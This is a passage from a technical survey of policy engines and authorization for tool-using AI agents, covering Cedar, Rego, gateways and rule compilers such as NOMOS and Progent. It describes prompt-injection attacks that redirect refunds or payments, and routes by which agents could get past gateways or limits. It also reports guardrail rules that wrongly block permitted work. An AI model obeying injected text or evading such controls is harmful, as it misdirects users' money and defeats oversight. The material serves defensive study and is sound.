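Here *P* is the policy, and *M*(*P*) is the set of credentials and checks that implement it. *E*(*M*(*P*)) is the set of effects those controls would let happen. The function *α* translates these effects into the policy's terms, such as which content went to which recipient, and ⟦*P*⟧ is the set of effects the policy allows. The formula means that the policy must permit everything the controls let through.

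In the mail example, the right-hand side contains one pair, the summary and Alice. The left-hand side contains every message the agent could send to anyone, including the summary sent to Bob, so the condition fails. To satisfy it, the system can have the mail service check the recipient and content, or check them before the request reaches the service. The controls may be stricter than the policy, which blocks some useful work but does not violate the policy.

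To enforce a limit on a total, the formula has to cover the whole sequence of actions. If the shop allows a customer $1,000 in total refunds but issues a credential for "refunds under $500", three $490 refunds each satisfy the credential but together come to $1,470, which exceeds the limit.

The condition can also stop holding after the shop has checked it, because tools change. Suppose the shop's courier tool starts copying customers' addresses to an analytics company. Its name, arguments and credential stay the same, but it now has an effect the policy never allowed. Zhou and Zhang propose that each tool come with a description of the data it reads, the recipients it sends data to and the changes it makes, so that software can compare these effects with the policy. Someone would have to keep the descriptions up to date, which is difficult when the tool belongs to another company and the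 shop can't inspect its code.

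## How a policy engine decides and where its decision is enforced

A policy engine combines the checks on role, scope and context into one decision to allow or deny the call. Cedar, the language of the shop's two refund rules, does this with a procedure short enough to work through by hand. Other software then has to enforce the decision, and its place in the system determines which calls it can stop.

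### How Cedar reaches a decision

According to Cedar's documentation, every request is a question of whether a given principal can take an action on a resource in a context. For the kettle refund in Amazon's system, the principal is the customer, the action is process_refund, the resource is the gateway, and the context is the call's arguments and the current time.

With the names shortened, the shop's two rules look like this:

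```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount < 500 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { context.input.orderDate.offset(duration("90d")) < context.system.now };
```

The second rule adds 90 days to the order date and applies if the result is already in the past. The engine tests each rule separately and then combines the results:

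1. If any forbid rule applies, the answer is deny.
2. If no forbid rule applies and at least one permit rule does, the answer is allow.
3. If no rule applies, the answer is deny.

Suppose the permit rules are *P*₁ to *P*ₘ and the forbid rules are *F*₁ to *F*ₙ, each either true or false for a given request. Then

allow = (*P*₁ or … or *P*ₘ) and not (*F*₁ or … or *F*ₙ).

An engine with no rules denies everything, because it has no permit rule that could be true. If even one forbid rule is true, the engine denies the request, however many permit rules apply. The order of the rules makes no difference, because the engine combines rules of each kind with "or", which gives the same result in any order, and testing one rule can't change the result of another. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so reordering their rules can let through traffic that was previously blocked.

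An exception in a forbid rule only switches off the prohibition, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* points out. It does not grant permission, though it is easy to misread that way. Suppose the shop forbids refunds after 90 days "unless the customer is Platinum". The engine still denies a Platinum customer a $620 refund on an older order, because no permit rule covers $620.

### Five refund requests

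The table applies the two rules to five calls on December 1, 2026.

| Proposed call | Does the permit rule apply? | Does the forbid rule apply? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $120 on the customer's 30-day-old order | Yes | No | Allow |
| Refund $620 on the same order | No | No | Deny |
| Refund $120 on the customer's 100-day-old order | Yes | Yes | Deny |
| Change a price, using a tool that no rule mentions | No | No | Deny |
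| Refund $120 on another customer's 30-day-old order | Yes | No | Allow |

Cedar's guide to writing rules calls a refusal "implicit" if nothing permits the call, as with the $620 refund and the price change. The refusal on the 100-day-old order is "explicit", because a rule forbids it. A new rule that lets managers refund up to $2,000 would allow a manager's $620 refund. No new permit rule could allow the refund on the 100-day-old order; that would require changing the rule that forbids it.

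The last refund goes through because neither rule mentions ownership. The engine worked correctly, since it enforces only the written rules, but those rules omit a condition that a human clerk would take for granted. Smaller mistakes can also make a rule differ from the requirement behind it. AWS's guide to Cedar policies states a requirement that refunds be "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below $500.

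Cedar can express ownership if the application supplies the facts. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, use a to-do list application as their example, and one of its rules lets users do anything to a list they own. A similar rule for refunds would treat the order as the resource:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"process_refund", resource)
when { resource.owner == principal && context.input.refundAmount < 500 };
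```

This rule has to replace the old permit rule. If the shop keeps both, the old rule still allows refunds on other people's orders, because one matching permit rule is enough. The shop could instead keep the old rule and forbid refunds on orders the customer doesn't own. That prohibition would also override any permit rule that someone adds later.

Neither version works as written in Amazon's system, where the resource is the gateway. But AWS lets a company run its own code, called an interceptor, before the gateway forwards a call. That code could check who owns the order and return an error if it belongs to someone else.

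### Amazon's AgentCore gateway

AgentCore is Amazon's service for building and hosting agents. A company stores its rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway between its agents and their tools (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). The gateway blocks every tool call that no rule permits.

The gateway also filters the list of tools the model receives. When an agent requests the list, the gateway has the customer's token but no tool arguments, so Cedar evaluates the rules as far as it can without the arguments. The gateway then omits any tool that would be denied whatever its arguments were. It omits the price-changing tool because no rule permits it, but keeps the refund tool because some refunds would be allowed. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore* notes that a tool's presence on the list does not guarantee that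 a particular call will succeed.

Hiding tools mainly saves the agent from wasting time on calls that can't succeed. As with KAIJU, the model can still name a tool that is not on its list, and the call then fails because no rule permits it. AWS therefore goes a little too far in arguing that hiding tools eliminates a whole class of risk because a model can't attempt to call a tool it doesn't know exists.

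AWS evaluates policy only for tools. An MCP server can also offer resources, such as files for the model to read, and prompts, which are ready-made templates, and the gateway always lets requests for these through. If the shop's server published customer records as resources, no Cedar rule at the gateway would keep the agent from reading them.

A gateway can also record decisions without enforcing them. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings with the same name. One applies to a single rule, which the engine evaluates on real traffic without letting it affect the decision. AWS counts the requests where the rule would have changed the decision, so the shop can see how many refunds a new limit would have blocked before turning it on. The other setting applies to the whole engine and makes the gateway ignore every denial, including those from rules marked as active. If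 the shop leaves this setting on by mistake, refunds that its rules forbid will be logged but still paid.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) uses "mediation" for observing and evaluating a step, and "enforcement" for blocking or changing it. The paper argues that a system should observe even the steps it won't block, because later decisions may depend on them. For example, the shop has no reason to block an order lookup, but a later rule may check whether it happened.

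### Open Policy Agent and Rego

Agent gateways and similar products evaluate policies written in languages such as Cedar, Rego and CEL, according to *guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions these controls check. Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine that companies also use for servers, networks and software releases.

Open Policy Agent's documentation describes an engine that makes decisions and leaves enforcement to the software that asked. OPA accepts any structured data as input, so the shop's application could send the customer's identifier, the proposed call and the order record from its own database. A refund policy in Rego might look like this:

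```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "process_refund"
    input.amount < 500
    input.order.age_days <= 90
    input.order.customer == input.customer
}
```

All four lines inside the braces must be true. Checking ownership takes one line here because the application has supplied the order record. OPA can also return more than allow or deny, such as a list of problems or a note that a manager has to approve the refund.

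This flexibility leaves more to the policy author. Cedar denies requests by default, but in Rego the author has to set that default in a line that begins with "default". Without that line, a request that doesn't meet the conditions produces "undefined" instead of false, and the software that requested the decision has to treat "undefined" as a refusal.

Rego also has no built-in rule that a prohibition overrides a permission. When several rules share a name, only one of them has to hold. If someone adds a second "allow" rule for loyal customers and forgets the limit on order age, those customers can get refunds on any order, however old. The policy's author can prevent this by defining violations in separate rules and allowing a refund only when there are none.

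The example in OPA's documentation uses such a list to check a company's servers, and allows the setup if no server breaks a rule. Using this as the only condition for refunds would be risky. A call that no rule forbids would produce no violations, so the policy would allow it even with "default allow := false" at the top. The same would happen if the application didn't send the order's age, because a missing age can't exceed 90 days. The policy above avoids both problems by listing the conditions a refund must meet.

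### What Cedar gives up

Cutler and colleagues wanted Cedar to be expressive, fast, safe and easy to analyse, and they acknowledge that expressiveness conflicts with the other three aims. They left out general loops and gave rules no way to change anything. A Cedar rule can test whether a list contains a certain product but, unlike a Rego rule, it can't go through a list of items and add up the prices. According to AWS, Cedar also lacks regular expressions, a common notation for describing patterns in text, and offers only a simple wildcard.

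In return, every evaluation finishes, and a program can translate the rules into logical formulas and prove things about them. Developers can then check rules for mistakes before using them, including rules that a language model drafted.

Cedar is also fast. Cutler and colleagues found it 42.8 to 80.8 times faster than Rego on three sample applications, though they designed Cedar and so were not neutral judges. This speed hardly matters for a refund agent, because a language model can take seconds to write the call, while a single evaluation in Microsoft's own policy software takes under 0.1 milliseconds, according to its *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*. The ability to analyse the rules is a much better reason to choose Cedar.

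Cedar gives up more by being stateless. *Agent Safety is a Box* (Brooker, 2026), an essay by an AWS engineer, gives the example of a policy that limits a refund to the purchase price and allows one refund per order. Cedar can't enforce either condition from the call alone, because the purchase price is in the shop's records and the one-refund limit depends on earlier refunds.

Microsoft gives another example, in which an agent has permission to read a customer database and to post on Slack. Each call is fine by itself, but together they can publish the customer list.

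### Rules that look back at earlier calls

This summer AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can refer to earlier calls in the same session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives an example rule that allows a transfer only to an account that an earlier lookup returned. The shop could likewise allow a refund only on an order that a lookup returned in the past hour. If the lookup tool returns only the signed-in customer's orders, this rule stops refunds on other people's orders. If the tool can return anyone's orders, injected text can make the model look up order 3908 first, and the rule then allows the refund.

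A running total in Dogwood can fail the same way as the refund limit that two agents checked at once. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) recounts AWS's example of a $5,000 cap and three $2,000 transfers that arrive together. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three, because none has completed yet. Changing one word, so that the rule adds up requested transfers instead, brings the total to $6,000 at the third transfer, which is refused.

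Dogwood lacks some of Cedar's advantages. Cedar's analysis tools don't work on conditions that refer to history, and evaluation can slow down as the record of events grows, so AWS made Dogwood a separate language and left Cedar unchanged.

A caller can get around a refund limit in Dogwood by starting a new session. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the caller supplies the session's identifier and that a new session starts with an empty history. AWS warns that such a limit won't hold against a determined caller. If the shop's application starts a session for each chat, a customer can collect one $490 refund per chat. A rule can also cover at most 24 hours, so a monthly limit has to come from the shop's own database.

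### Inside the agent program, at a gateway, or further down

Mellafe Zuvic notes that ScopeGate's decision function can run inside the application, in a small proxy next to it, or in a central gateway. The location doesn't affect security as long as every call with side effects passes through the check. But this is much harder to ensure in some locations than in others, and the information available to the check also depends on the location.

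| Where the check runs | What it can see | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent program | The conversation, the login, the proposed call | Tool calls that the program makes in the usual way | Code in the same program that skips the check |
| At a gateway | The token, the tool's name, the arguments, earlier calls through the gateway | Calls from any agent that connects through it | Direct connections, and anything a tool does after the call starts |
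| At the service | Its own records, such as who owns an order | Every request to that service, including those from staff | Actions on other services |
| In the operating system | Files, programs and network connections | Any attempt to use a blocked file or address | Bad requests to a permitted address |

**Inside the program.** Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is a library that developers add to their agent's code. A check inside the program has the most information because it can read the conversation as well as the tool call, but it works only if the rest of the program calls it. Microsoft says the toolkit provides no operating-system isolation and recommends adding containers and network rules to catch attempts to escape.

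Checks inside programs also tend to multiply. Microsoft says companies end up with rules scattered across system prompts, application code, content filters and policy engines. Ordinary policy engines don't solve this because they don't model an agent's loop, so they don't specify when to ask for a decision or what information to collect first.

**At a gateway.** A gateway can apply one set of rules to many agents, regardless of who built them. If the shop's support agent and returns agent both connect through the gateway, the $500 limit applies to both, and the shop can change it in one place. But the gateway receives the request without the reasons for it, so it can't distinguish a refund that a customer asked for from one that came from a line in a damage report unless the request includes a record of where the order number came from.

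When the service enforces the policy, its refund function can check the order's owner, its price and any earlier refunds at the moment of payment. These checks also guard against the same mistake by a clerk issuing a refund by hand. But each service needs its own checks, and the shop can't add rules to another company's service.

**In the operating system.** *ActPlane* (2026) points out that a tool can get around checks on its calls by starting another program. The operating system can restrict that program, as it can shell commands, but it can't check whether the amount of a refund is appropriate. Its error messages may report only that something failed, which can confuse the agent.

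The shop should enforce its refund rules in several of these places. The gateway is a good place for the $500 limit, which applies to every agent. The refund function is the best place to check ownership and earlier refunds, because it has the records. The operating system or the network can block any other route from the agent to the payment service.

### Can an agent get around the gateway?

AWS describes its gateway as a checkpoint that the model "can't circumvent". The same article specifies that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway, so the claim is true only for that traffic.

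Brooker says AWS intends to meet the condition by running the agent in an isolated environment whose network settings let it send data only to the gateway. This restriction holds whatever the model outputs, and it also applies to any code the model generates. A company that runs its agent on its own servers and only instructs it to use the gateway does not have this protection.

*Stop Means Stop* (2026) describes how to get a similar result on an ordinary Linux machine. The operating system limits the tool's process to network connections within the machine, where the check is the only route to the outside. This covers everything the process does over the network, including emails and payments. It doesn't cover files, shared memory or messages to other programs on the same machine, which need separate restrictions.

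*A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) states formally that a system's guarantees hold only for operations that pass through an enforcement point. Other operations never get a decision, so even a deny-by-default rule doesn't apply to them. The paper recommends an audit that lists every path by which an agent can change something outside its own boundary.

In the shop, such an audit might find:

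- a payment key in the agent's settings, left over from testing, which works without the gateway
- a database login that can mark an order as refunded
- a code execution tool that the model's vendor runs on its own servers
- a second agent that accepts requests from the first and has its own connection to the payment service

The shop can close the first path by deleting the key and giving the payment credentials only to the gateway or the refund function. An agent that reaches the payment service directly would then be unable to log in. This is worth doing even when the network rules are good, because someone may later change them and open a path by accident.

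Brooker adds in a footnote that the tools themselves must not be open to misuse as deputies. If the shop's gateway permits a tool that forwards any request to any address, the agent can use that tool to do almost anything while still going through the gateway.

### Errors that let calls through

Suppose the model leaves the order date out of a refund call and the tool's schema allows that. The forbid rule adds 90 days to the order date, so evaluating it without a date produces an error. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. The permit rule still applies, so the shop refunds an order that may be years old.

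Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but worried that adding one faulty rule to an application with 100 working ones might make it refuse everything. Cedar therefore returns any errors along with its answer, and the application can decide how to handle them. For refunds, the enforcement point should refuse any call whose answer comes with an error.

Cedar also has a validator, which checks rules against a schema before use. If the schema marks the date as optional, the validator requires the rule to test that the date is present before using it. A forbid rule with that test doesn't apply when the date is missing, so the refund still goes through. Putting the 90-day condition in the permit rule is safer, because a refund then needs both a small amount and a recent date, and a missing date leads to a refusal. In general, facts that must be true belong in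 permit rules, and forbid rules are better for facts that the system can always establish.

Microsoft's toolkit denies a call if an error occurs during evaluation, but by default it allows every call if a developer forgets to load any policies. Microsoft warns that the dashboard may still show the agent as "governed" in that case. A shop should use the stricter setting, which denies calls by default. It can also regularly send a refund call that the rules should refuse, using a dummy order, and raise an alarm if the call succeeds.

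### Outages and rule changes

When an engine that fails closed goes down, the agent's work stops. With a central gateway, one outage can stop every agent in the company. Running several copies of the engine reduces the risk, although a faulty rule will reach all of them.

When a company adds or changes a Dogwood rule that refers to history, AWS ends the active sessions, and the next request in each one fails. The agent then has to start a new session with an empty history, so a customer who had reached the session's refund limit just before the update can receive refunds up to that limit again.

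Some calls don't need to stop during an outage. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* advises that any exception to failing closed be explicit, auditable and specific to one policy. The shop might let the agent keep looking up a customer's own orders while the engine is down, but hold all refunds until it returns. The shop would then have to decide whether a refund's eligibility depends on the date the customer asked or the date the engine checks the request. The forbid rule compares the order date with the current time, so if a customer asks on day 89 and the engine comes back on day 91, the engine will refuse the refund even though she asked in time.

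## Turning written policy into rules a machine can enforce

Most shops already have a refund policy, usually written in English for human staff. A policy engine needs rules stated in terms of tool names, arguments and recorded facts. These rules can come from three places.

| Source of the rules | Example in the shop | Works well for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| An operator writes them | An engineer writes the $500 limit in Cedar | A few stable limits | It takes skill, and somebody has to keep the rules up to date |
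| A program compiles them from a policy document | Software turns the refund manual into rules, once for each version | Long manuals | The translation can lose or distort a condition |
| A model derives them from the user's task | "Refund my kettle" becomes permission for one refund on order 4471 | Tasks that nobody planned for | The request may leave out something the rule needs |

Zhou and Zhang also describe systems that learn a user's preferences, such as which data she is usually willing to share. Whatever its source, a rule can only use conditions the software can evaluate. If the shop's manual promises refunds for "genuine hardship", no translator can turn that promise into a reliable rule, because no database field records hardship.

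### Two benchmarks

Researchers test such rules mainly on two benchmarks. One of them, τ²-bench, tests whether a customer service agent follows a written policy. The agent gets tools for changing a simulated company's database, and a second language model plays the customer. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes policies of hundreds of lines on matters such as bookings, cancellations and refunds. The benchmark includes 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks.

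The benchmark compares the final state of the database with the correct one. It also measures consistency with a score called pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all of *k* attempts. If the agent succeeded in *c* of *n* attempts, the estimate is

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. An agent that succeeds in four of five attempts scores 4/5, or 80 percent, for *k* = 1, but only 6/10, or 60 percent, for *k* = 2.

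An agent can reach the correct final state and still violate the policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) found violations in 52 of the 239 retail runs that an unguarded agent passed. The most common violation was making a second change after the customer had said "yes" only once.

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind the Fides and ActGov results, measures resistance to prompt injection. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 949 attack cases. In one, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the bill file contains a message, written as if from the user, requesting a transfer to the attacker's account. An attack normally counts as successful if the attacker's goal is achieved in the simulated environment. For a few goals, however, AgentDojo checks the calls the agent attempted, so it can count an attack as successful even if a guardrail blocked every harmful call.

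### How Amazon checks a drafted rule

AWS lets a language model write Cedar rules and uses other software to check them. AWS describes the loop as follows.

1. An administrator describes in plain English which tools the agent may call and under what conditions.
2. A language model translates the description into Cedar.
3. Software generates a schema from the tools' descriptions, and Cedar's validator confirms that the rules mention only tools and arguments that exist.
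4. A program called Cedar Analysis converts each rule into a logical formula and looks for rules that permit everything, permit nothing or contain impossible conditions.
5. Any errors go back into the loop to guide a corrected draft.

One of AWS's examples is a refund rule for Gold and Platinum customers. Its author, human or model, has joined the two tiers with "and" (written &&) instead of "or":

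```
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Gold" &&
principal.getTag("customer_tier") == "Platinum"
```

No customer has both tiers, so the rule never permits a refund. A few test refunds would reveal that something was wrong, but automated reasoning can prove that every possible refund fails. The program determines whether any request could make the rule's condition true, and here none could. If no request could make the condition false, the rule permits everything, as in AWS's example of a discount for orders of "at least 100" or "fewer than 100" items.

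When a company attaches its rules to a gateway, Cedar Analysis examines the whole set, and AWS refuses to attach the rules if the analysis finds an error. Suppose one rule permits refunds under $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Each looks reasonable alone, but because a prohibition overrides a permission in Cedar, Gold customers get no refunds.

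Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule permits a bulk discount on 50 or more items unless the order includes limited-edition products. Someone changes the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 items. The extra condition makes the rule look stricter, but it narrows the exception, so the rule now permits more. An order for 73 limited-edition items used to fail and now gets the discount. Cedar Analysis reports the new version as "more permissive" because at least one request satisfies

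*New*(*x*) and not *Old*(*x*).

The comparison can't show whether the shop wanted to be more generous. The analysis finds inconsistencies within the rules, but it can't identify which of the two conflicting Gold rules is the mistake, and a consistent rule may still not be what the shop meant. For example, the shop's original two refund rules would pass the analysis even though neither checks who owns the order. AWS reports that the loop makes generated rules significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

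### NOMOS and the rule that blocked its own solution

NOMOS, a system Yu and colleagues published in October, compiles a whole policy document in four passes, only one of which uses a language model.

1. Parse: ordinary code splits the document into clauses and records where each one came from.
2. Extract: a language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block when [condition]", choosing the condition from a fixed list. It does this five times.
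3. Resolve: ordinary code compares each candidate with the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects the defective ones. A majority vote over the five runs then removes rules that the model produced only occasionally.
4. Materialize: the program writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it, and a report of everything it repaired or rejected.

A person has to prepare the list of conditions and two small tables, one of the tools that can satisfy each condition and one of the arguments each condition uses.

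The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. Two of those tools look up a customer by email address or by name and postcode, and they are the only way to authenticate anyone, so enforcing the rule would have stopped every customer at the first step. The resolve pass detected this conflict and removed the two tools from the rule's list.

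In most of the defects Yu and colleagues found, the model got the policy roughly right but attached the rule to the wrong tools.

| Defect | Example | Airline, of 79 candidates | Retail, of 53 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | Authentication before any action | 0 | 4 |
| The rule demands confirmation for harmless lookups | Asking permission to check a flight's status | 5 | 0 |
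| The condition reads an argument the tool doesn't have | An insurance condition on the tool that changes flights | 8 | 1 |
| No tool can ever satisfy the condition | Authentication at an airline with no authentication tool | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the program can't narrow it | A condition attached to "all tools" | 11 | 2 |
| Total | | 29 (36.7%) | 7 (13.2%) |

After the program merged duplicates and took the vote, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate experiment, Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, and the compiler produced 14 airline rules, 8 of which could not work, and 5 retail rules, 3 of which could not work.

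The checks were still needed with a stronger model. When a frontier model did the extraction, six of its 91 candidate airline rules referred to arguments that the tools didn't have. Another would have blocked all 14 airline tools until the user authenticated, which was impossible in that setting.

A defect can also make a rule too weak. In rules for AgentDojo, the model attached a condition that reads an argument called "recipient" to an email tool whose argument is called "recipients", so the rule never fired. Similar mismatches affected the Slack rules, and attacks got through in 15 of 105 Slack cases. After a check that compares the names repaired the rules, no attack got through.

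The checks cover one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. They also can't detect a rule that works mechanically but has the wrong meaning. While developing NOMOS on a telephone company's policy, the researchers compiled a clause requiring the agent to make sure a bill was overdue before asking the customer to pay it. The compiled rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send them.

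NOMOS looks for such mistakes by replaying recorded conversations in which an unguarded agent had completed the task. The payment rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in those conversations, so NOMOS flagged it. The recordings provide evidence of what the company meant, which Cedar Analysis lacks. But replaying them can reveal a mistake only if they include the relevant situation, and it would miss a rule that is merely too lax.

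### What the compiled rules prevented

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. They counted violations among the calls that change something, such as a booking or an order. They identified violations using separate rules they had written by hand, to avoid evaluating NOMOS with its own rules.

| | Violations without NOMOS | Violations with NOMOS |
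|---|---|---|
| Airline | 66.3% (234 of 353 calls) | 2.6% (3 of 116 calls) |
| Retail | 30.8% (188 of 611 calls) | 6.9% (40 of 582 calls) |

On the airline tasks, the agent also made only a third as many changes, because the gate refused 226 attempts. The share of tasks completed on a single attempt still rose from 39.2 to 47.6 percent. This rise was within the range of chance, but the improvements for two, three and four attempts in a row were not. In retail, the number of changes hardly fell, so inactivity can't explain the drop in violations. Task completion there went from 52.4 to 50.2 percent, also within the range of chance.

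The size of the reduction depends on how one reads the policy's requirement that the agent get a "yes" before changing anything. The researchers assumed that each change needs its own "yes". If one "yes" covers several changes announced together, violations still fall substantially, from 36.8 to 2.6 percent on the airline tasks and from 13.6 to 5.3 percent on the retail tasks.

These figures cover only the clauses in the hand-written rules, 16 for the airline and 11 for retail. The compiler produced candidates from 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy, and any clause it misses goes unenforced. More than half of the remaining retail violations came from two missed clauses, one about where refunds go and the other about exchanging an item for itself.

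Some refusals were also wrong. The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but a separate clause lets basic economy passengers upgrade their cabin on the same flights. The compiled rule blocked these upgrades. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets couldn't reveal it. It was found when a language model checked a sample of refusals against the full policy.

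Writing the rules by hand didn't give better results. The agent completed 42.8 percent of airline tasks on a single attempt with 16 hand-written rules, compared with 47.6 percent with the compiled rules and 46.4 percent with the frontier model's rules. For a shop with a long refund manual, compiling the rules is probably a better use of an engineer's time than writing them by hand, provided the engineer then reads the 10 or so resulting rules.

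NOMOS is a commercial product, and its makers have not released the compiler or the gate. They have published the rules, the hand-written checker, summary results and a sample of the blocked-call logs. Outsiders can inspect the rules NOMOS enforced but can't rerun the compilation, and they have to ask for the full transcripts.

### FORGE

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built and first circulated as PCAS, also compiles policy documents. A language model translates the policy into Datalog, a logic language whose rules can build on each other's conclusions. One of the paper's rules blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data influenced it:

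```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Other rules define a message as "tainted" if it depends on another tainted message, so the engine can trace an email back to a stranger's document through any number of tool results and agents.

After the policy is translated into rules, a coverage check looks for requirements with no corresponding rule, and a faithfulness check looks for rules the policy doesn't support. Neither check is guaranteed to catch every such error.

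Palumbo and colleagues used stronger agents than Yu and colleagues did: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, FORGE raised completion of the airline tasks from 74.7 to 81.5 percent and of the retail tasks from 86.3 to 87.4 percent, though Gemini's completion of the airline tasks fell from 82.5 to 81.0 percent. FORGE blocked nothing in most tasks. In the airline tasks where it blocked something, completion rose by 31.1 points, because an agent that is told why a call failed can often correct it.

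On AgentDojo, FORGE enforced rules about where each argument came from instead of the compiled business rules. With GPT-4o and a prompt that kept repeating the user's request, attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time without FORGE and 0.9 percent with it. The agent completed 83.7 percent of ordinary tasks without FORGE and 62.5 percent with it.

### Rules derived from the task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from the user's request instead of a policy document. Its example is a user who asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list in an email from Alice.

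1. A language model reads the request and writes a policy that allows only one action, searching for Alice's email.
2. The list turns out to ask for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user on Slack. The model proposes adding the tools for this. Since the new policy would allow more than the old one, it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name, and the change takes effect automatically.
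4. One of the emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the instruction fools the model into proposing an email permission, that proposal needs approval too.

If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, an update to *P*′ takes effect without approval only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned that hostile tool results might lead Progent's updates to loosen its restrictions. The solver Z3, which also checks ActGov's rules, now checks whether an update would do so. If it would, the update needs approval, so injected text cannot widen the agent's permissions unnoticed as long as the approver reads the request.

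Shi and colleagues report that Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent on AgentDojo and from 70.3 to 3.9 percent on another benchmark, ASB. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before. GPT-4o served as both the agent and the policy writer, and the test assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the policy. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6 percent of updates needed approval, so such review might be tolerable.

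MiniScope takes the agent's plan as its starting point. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, compute the smallest set of OAuth scopes that covers the planned calls, and the user then approves any that are new. If *x*ᵥ is 1 when the system requests scope *v* and 0 when it doesn't, the task is to

minimize Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

while making sure that at least one requested scope covers each call. The cost of a scope is the number of different calls it would allow. When the researchers had commercial language models choose the scopes instead, the models found the best set in only 70 to 83 percent of cases. Open-source models managed 20 to 34 percent.

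"Smallest" can be ambiguous, though. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that two sets of permissions can both be minimal when neither contains the other. Suppose an agent needs a delivery address, which it could get through permission to read either orders or customer profiles. MiniScope would choose the permission that allows fewer calls, even if it exposes more sensitive data.

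MiniScope also offers no protection against bad calls within a scope that the user has already approved.

### "Pay the bill" does not name the payee

Yu and colleagues compared Progent's public code with NOMOS on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Gemma 4 26B was the agent in every case and also wrote Progent's policies.

| | Successful attacks | Ordinary tasks completed | User's task completed during an attack |
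|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

Sixteen attacks got past Progent, and twelve of them involved two requests: to pay a bill "like last month" and to pay the bill in a certain file. Neither request names the account to pay. A policy derived from the request can allow a payment, but it has no account number to check the payment against, so it also allows payment to the attacker's account. The other four attacks involved refunds to someone the user hadn't named either.

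NOMOS did better because its rule came from a bank policy. The policy allows payments only to payees the user has named or who already appear in the account's transaction history, however the user phrases the request. But when the payee's account number appears only in the bill file, the rule stops the attack by blocking payment to anyone new, including the company that sent the genuine bill.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can be unclear which permissions a task requires, and that researchers have not agreed on criteria for judging least privilege. It recommends measuring wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks.

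The comparison favours NOMOS in some ways. AgentDojo has no written policy, so Yu and colleagues wrote the bank's policy themselves, knowing what the attacks were. They revised it once because a confirmation clause was blocking ordinary tasks. They generated Progent's policies with Gemma 4 26B rather than GPT-4o, which Progent's own tests used, and couldn't test it with hand-written policies because its public code doesn't include any. With only 16 different banking tasks, the 8.3-point difference on ordinary tasks could be due to chance.

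A fixed rule about payees also suits banking unusually well. Yu and colleagues wrote similar policies for the other three parts of AgentDojo. On the Slack tasks, successful attacks fell from 70.5 percent to zero, but completion of ordinary tasks fell from 90.5 to 14.3 percent. People often ask a Slack agent for things like a summary of an article a colleague has posted. To write it, the agent has to open a link that the user never named, which is also what an attacker wants it to do. Completion fell by 22.5 percentage points on the office tasks and by 5 on the travel tasks.

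A shop can combine the two sources. Progent lets an organisation write fixed prohibitions that no task-derived policy can override. The shop could set its $500 limit as one of these prohibitions and let the customer's request narrow the permission further, to a single refund on the order she picked from a menu.

### When the policy itself allows the harm

The zero for NOMOS in the banking test means that no attack met the benchmark's definition of success, but some injected payments still went through. One injected instruction asked for a transfer containing the account number of a friend who had recently shared a pizza dinner with the user. In 8 of the 288 attack cases, the agent instead sent the money to someone the user had paid before, usually the friend. The rule allowed this because the friend was in the transaction history.

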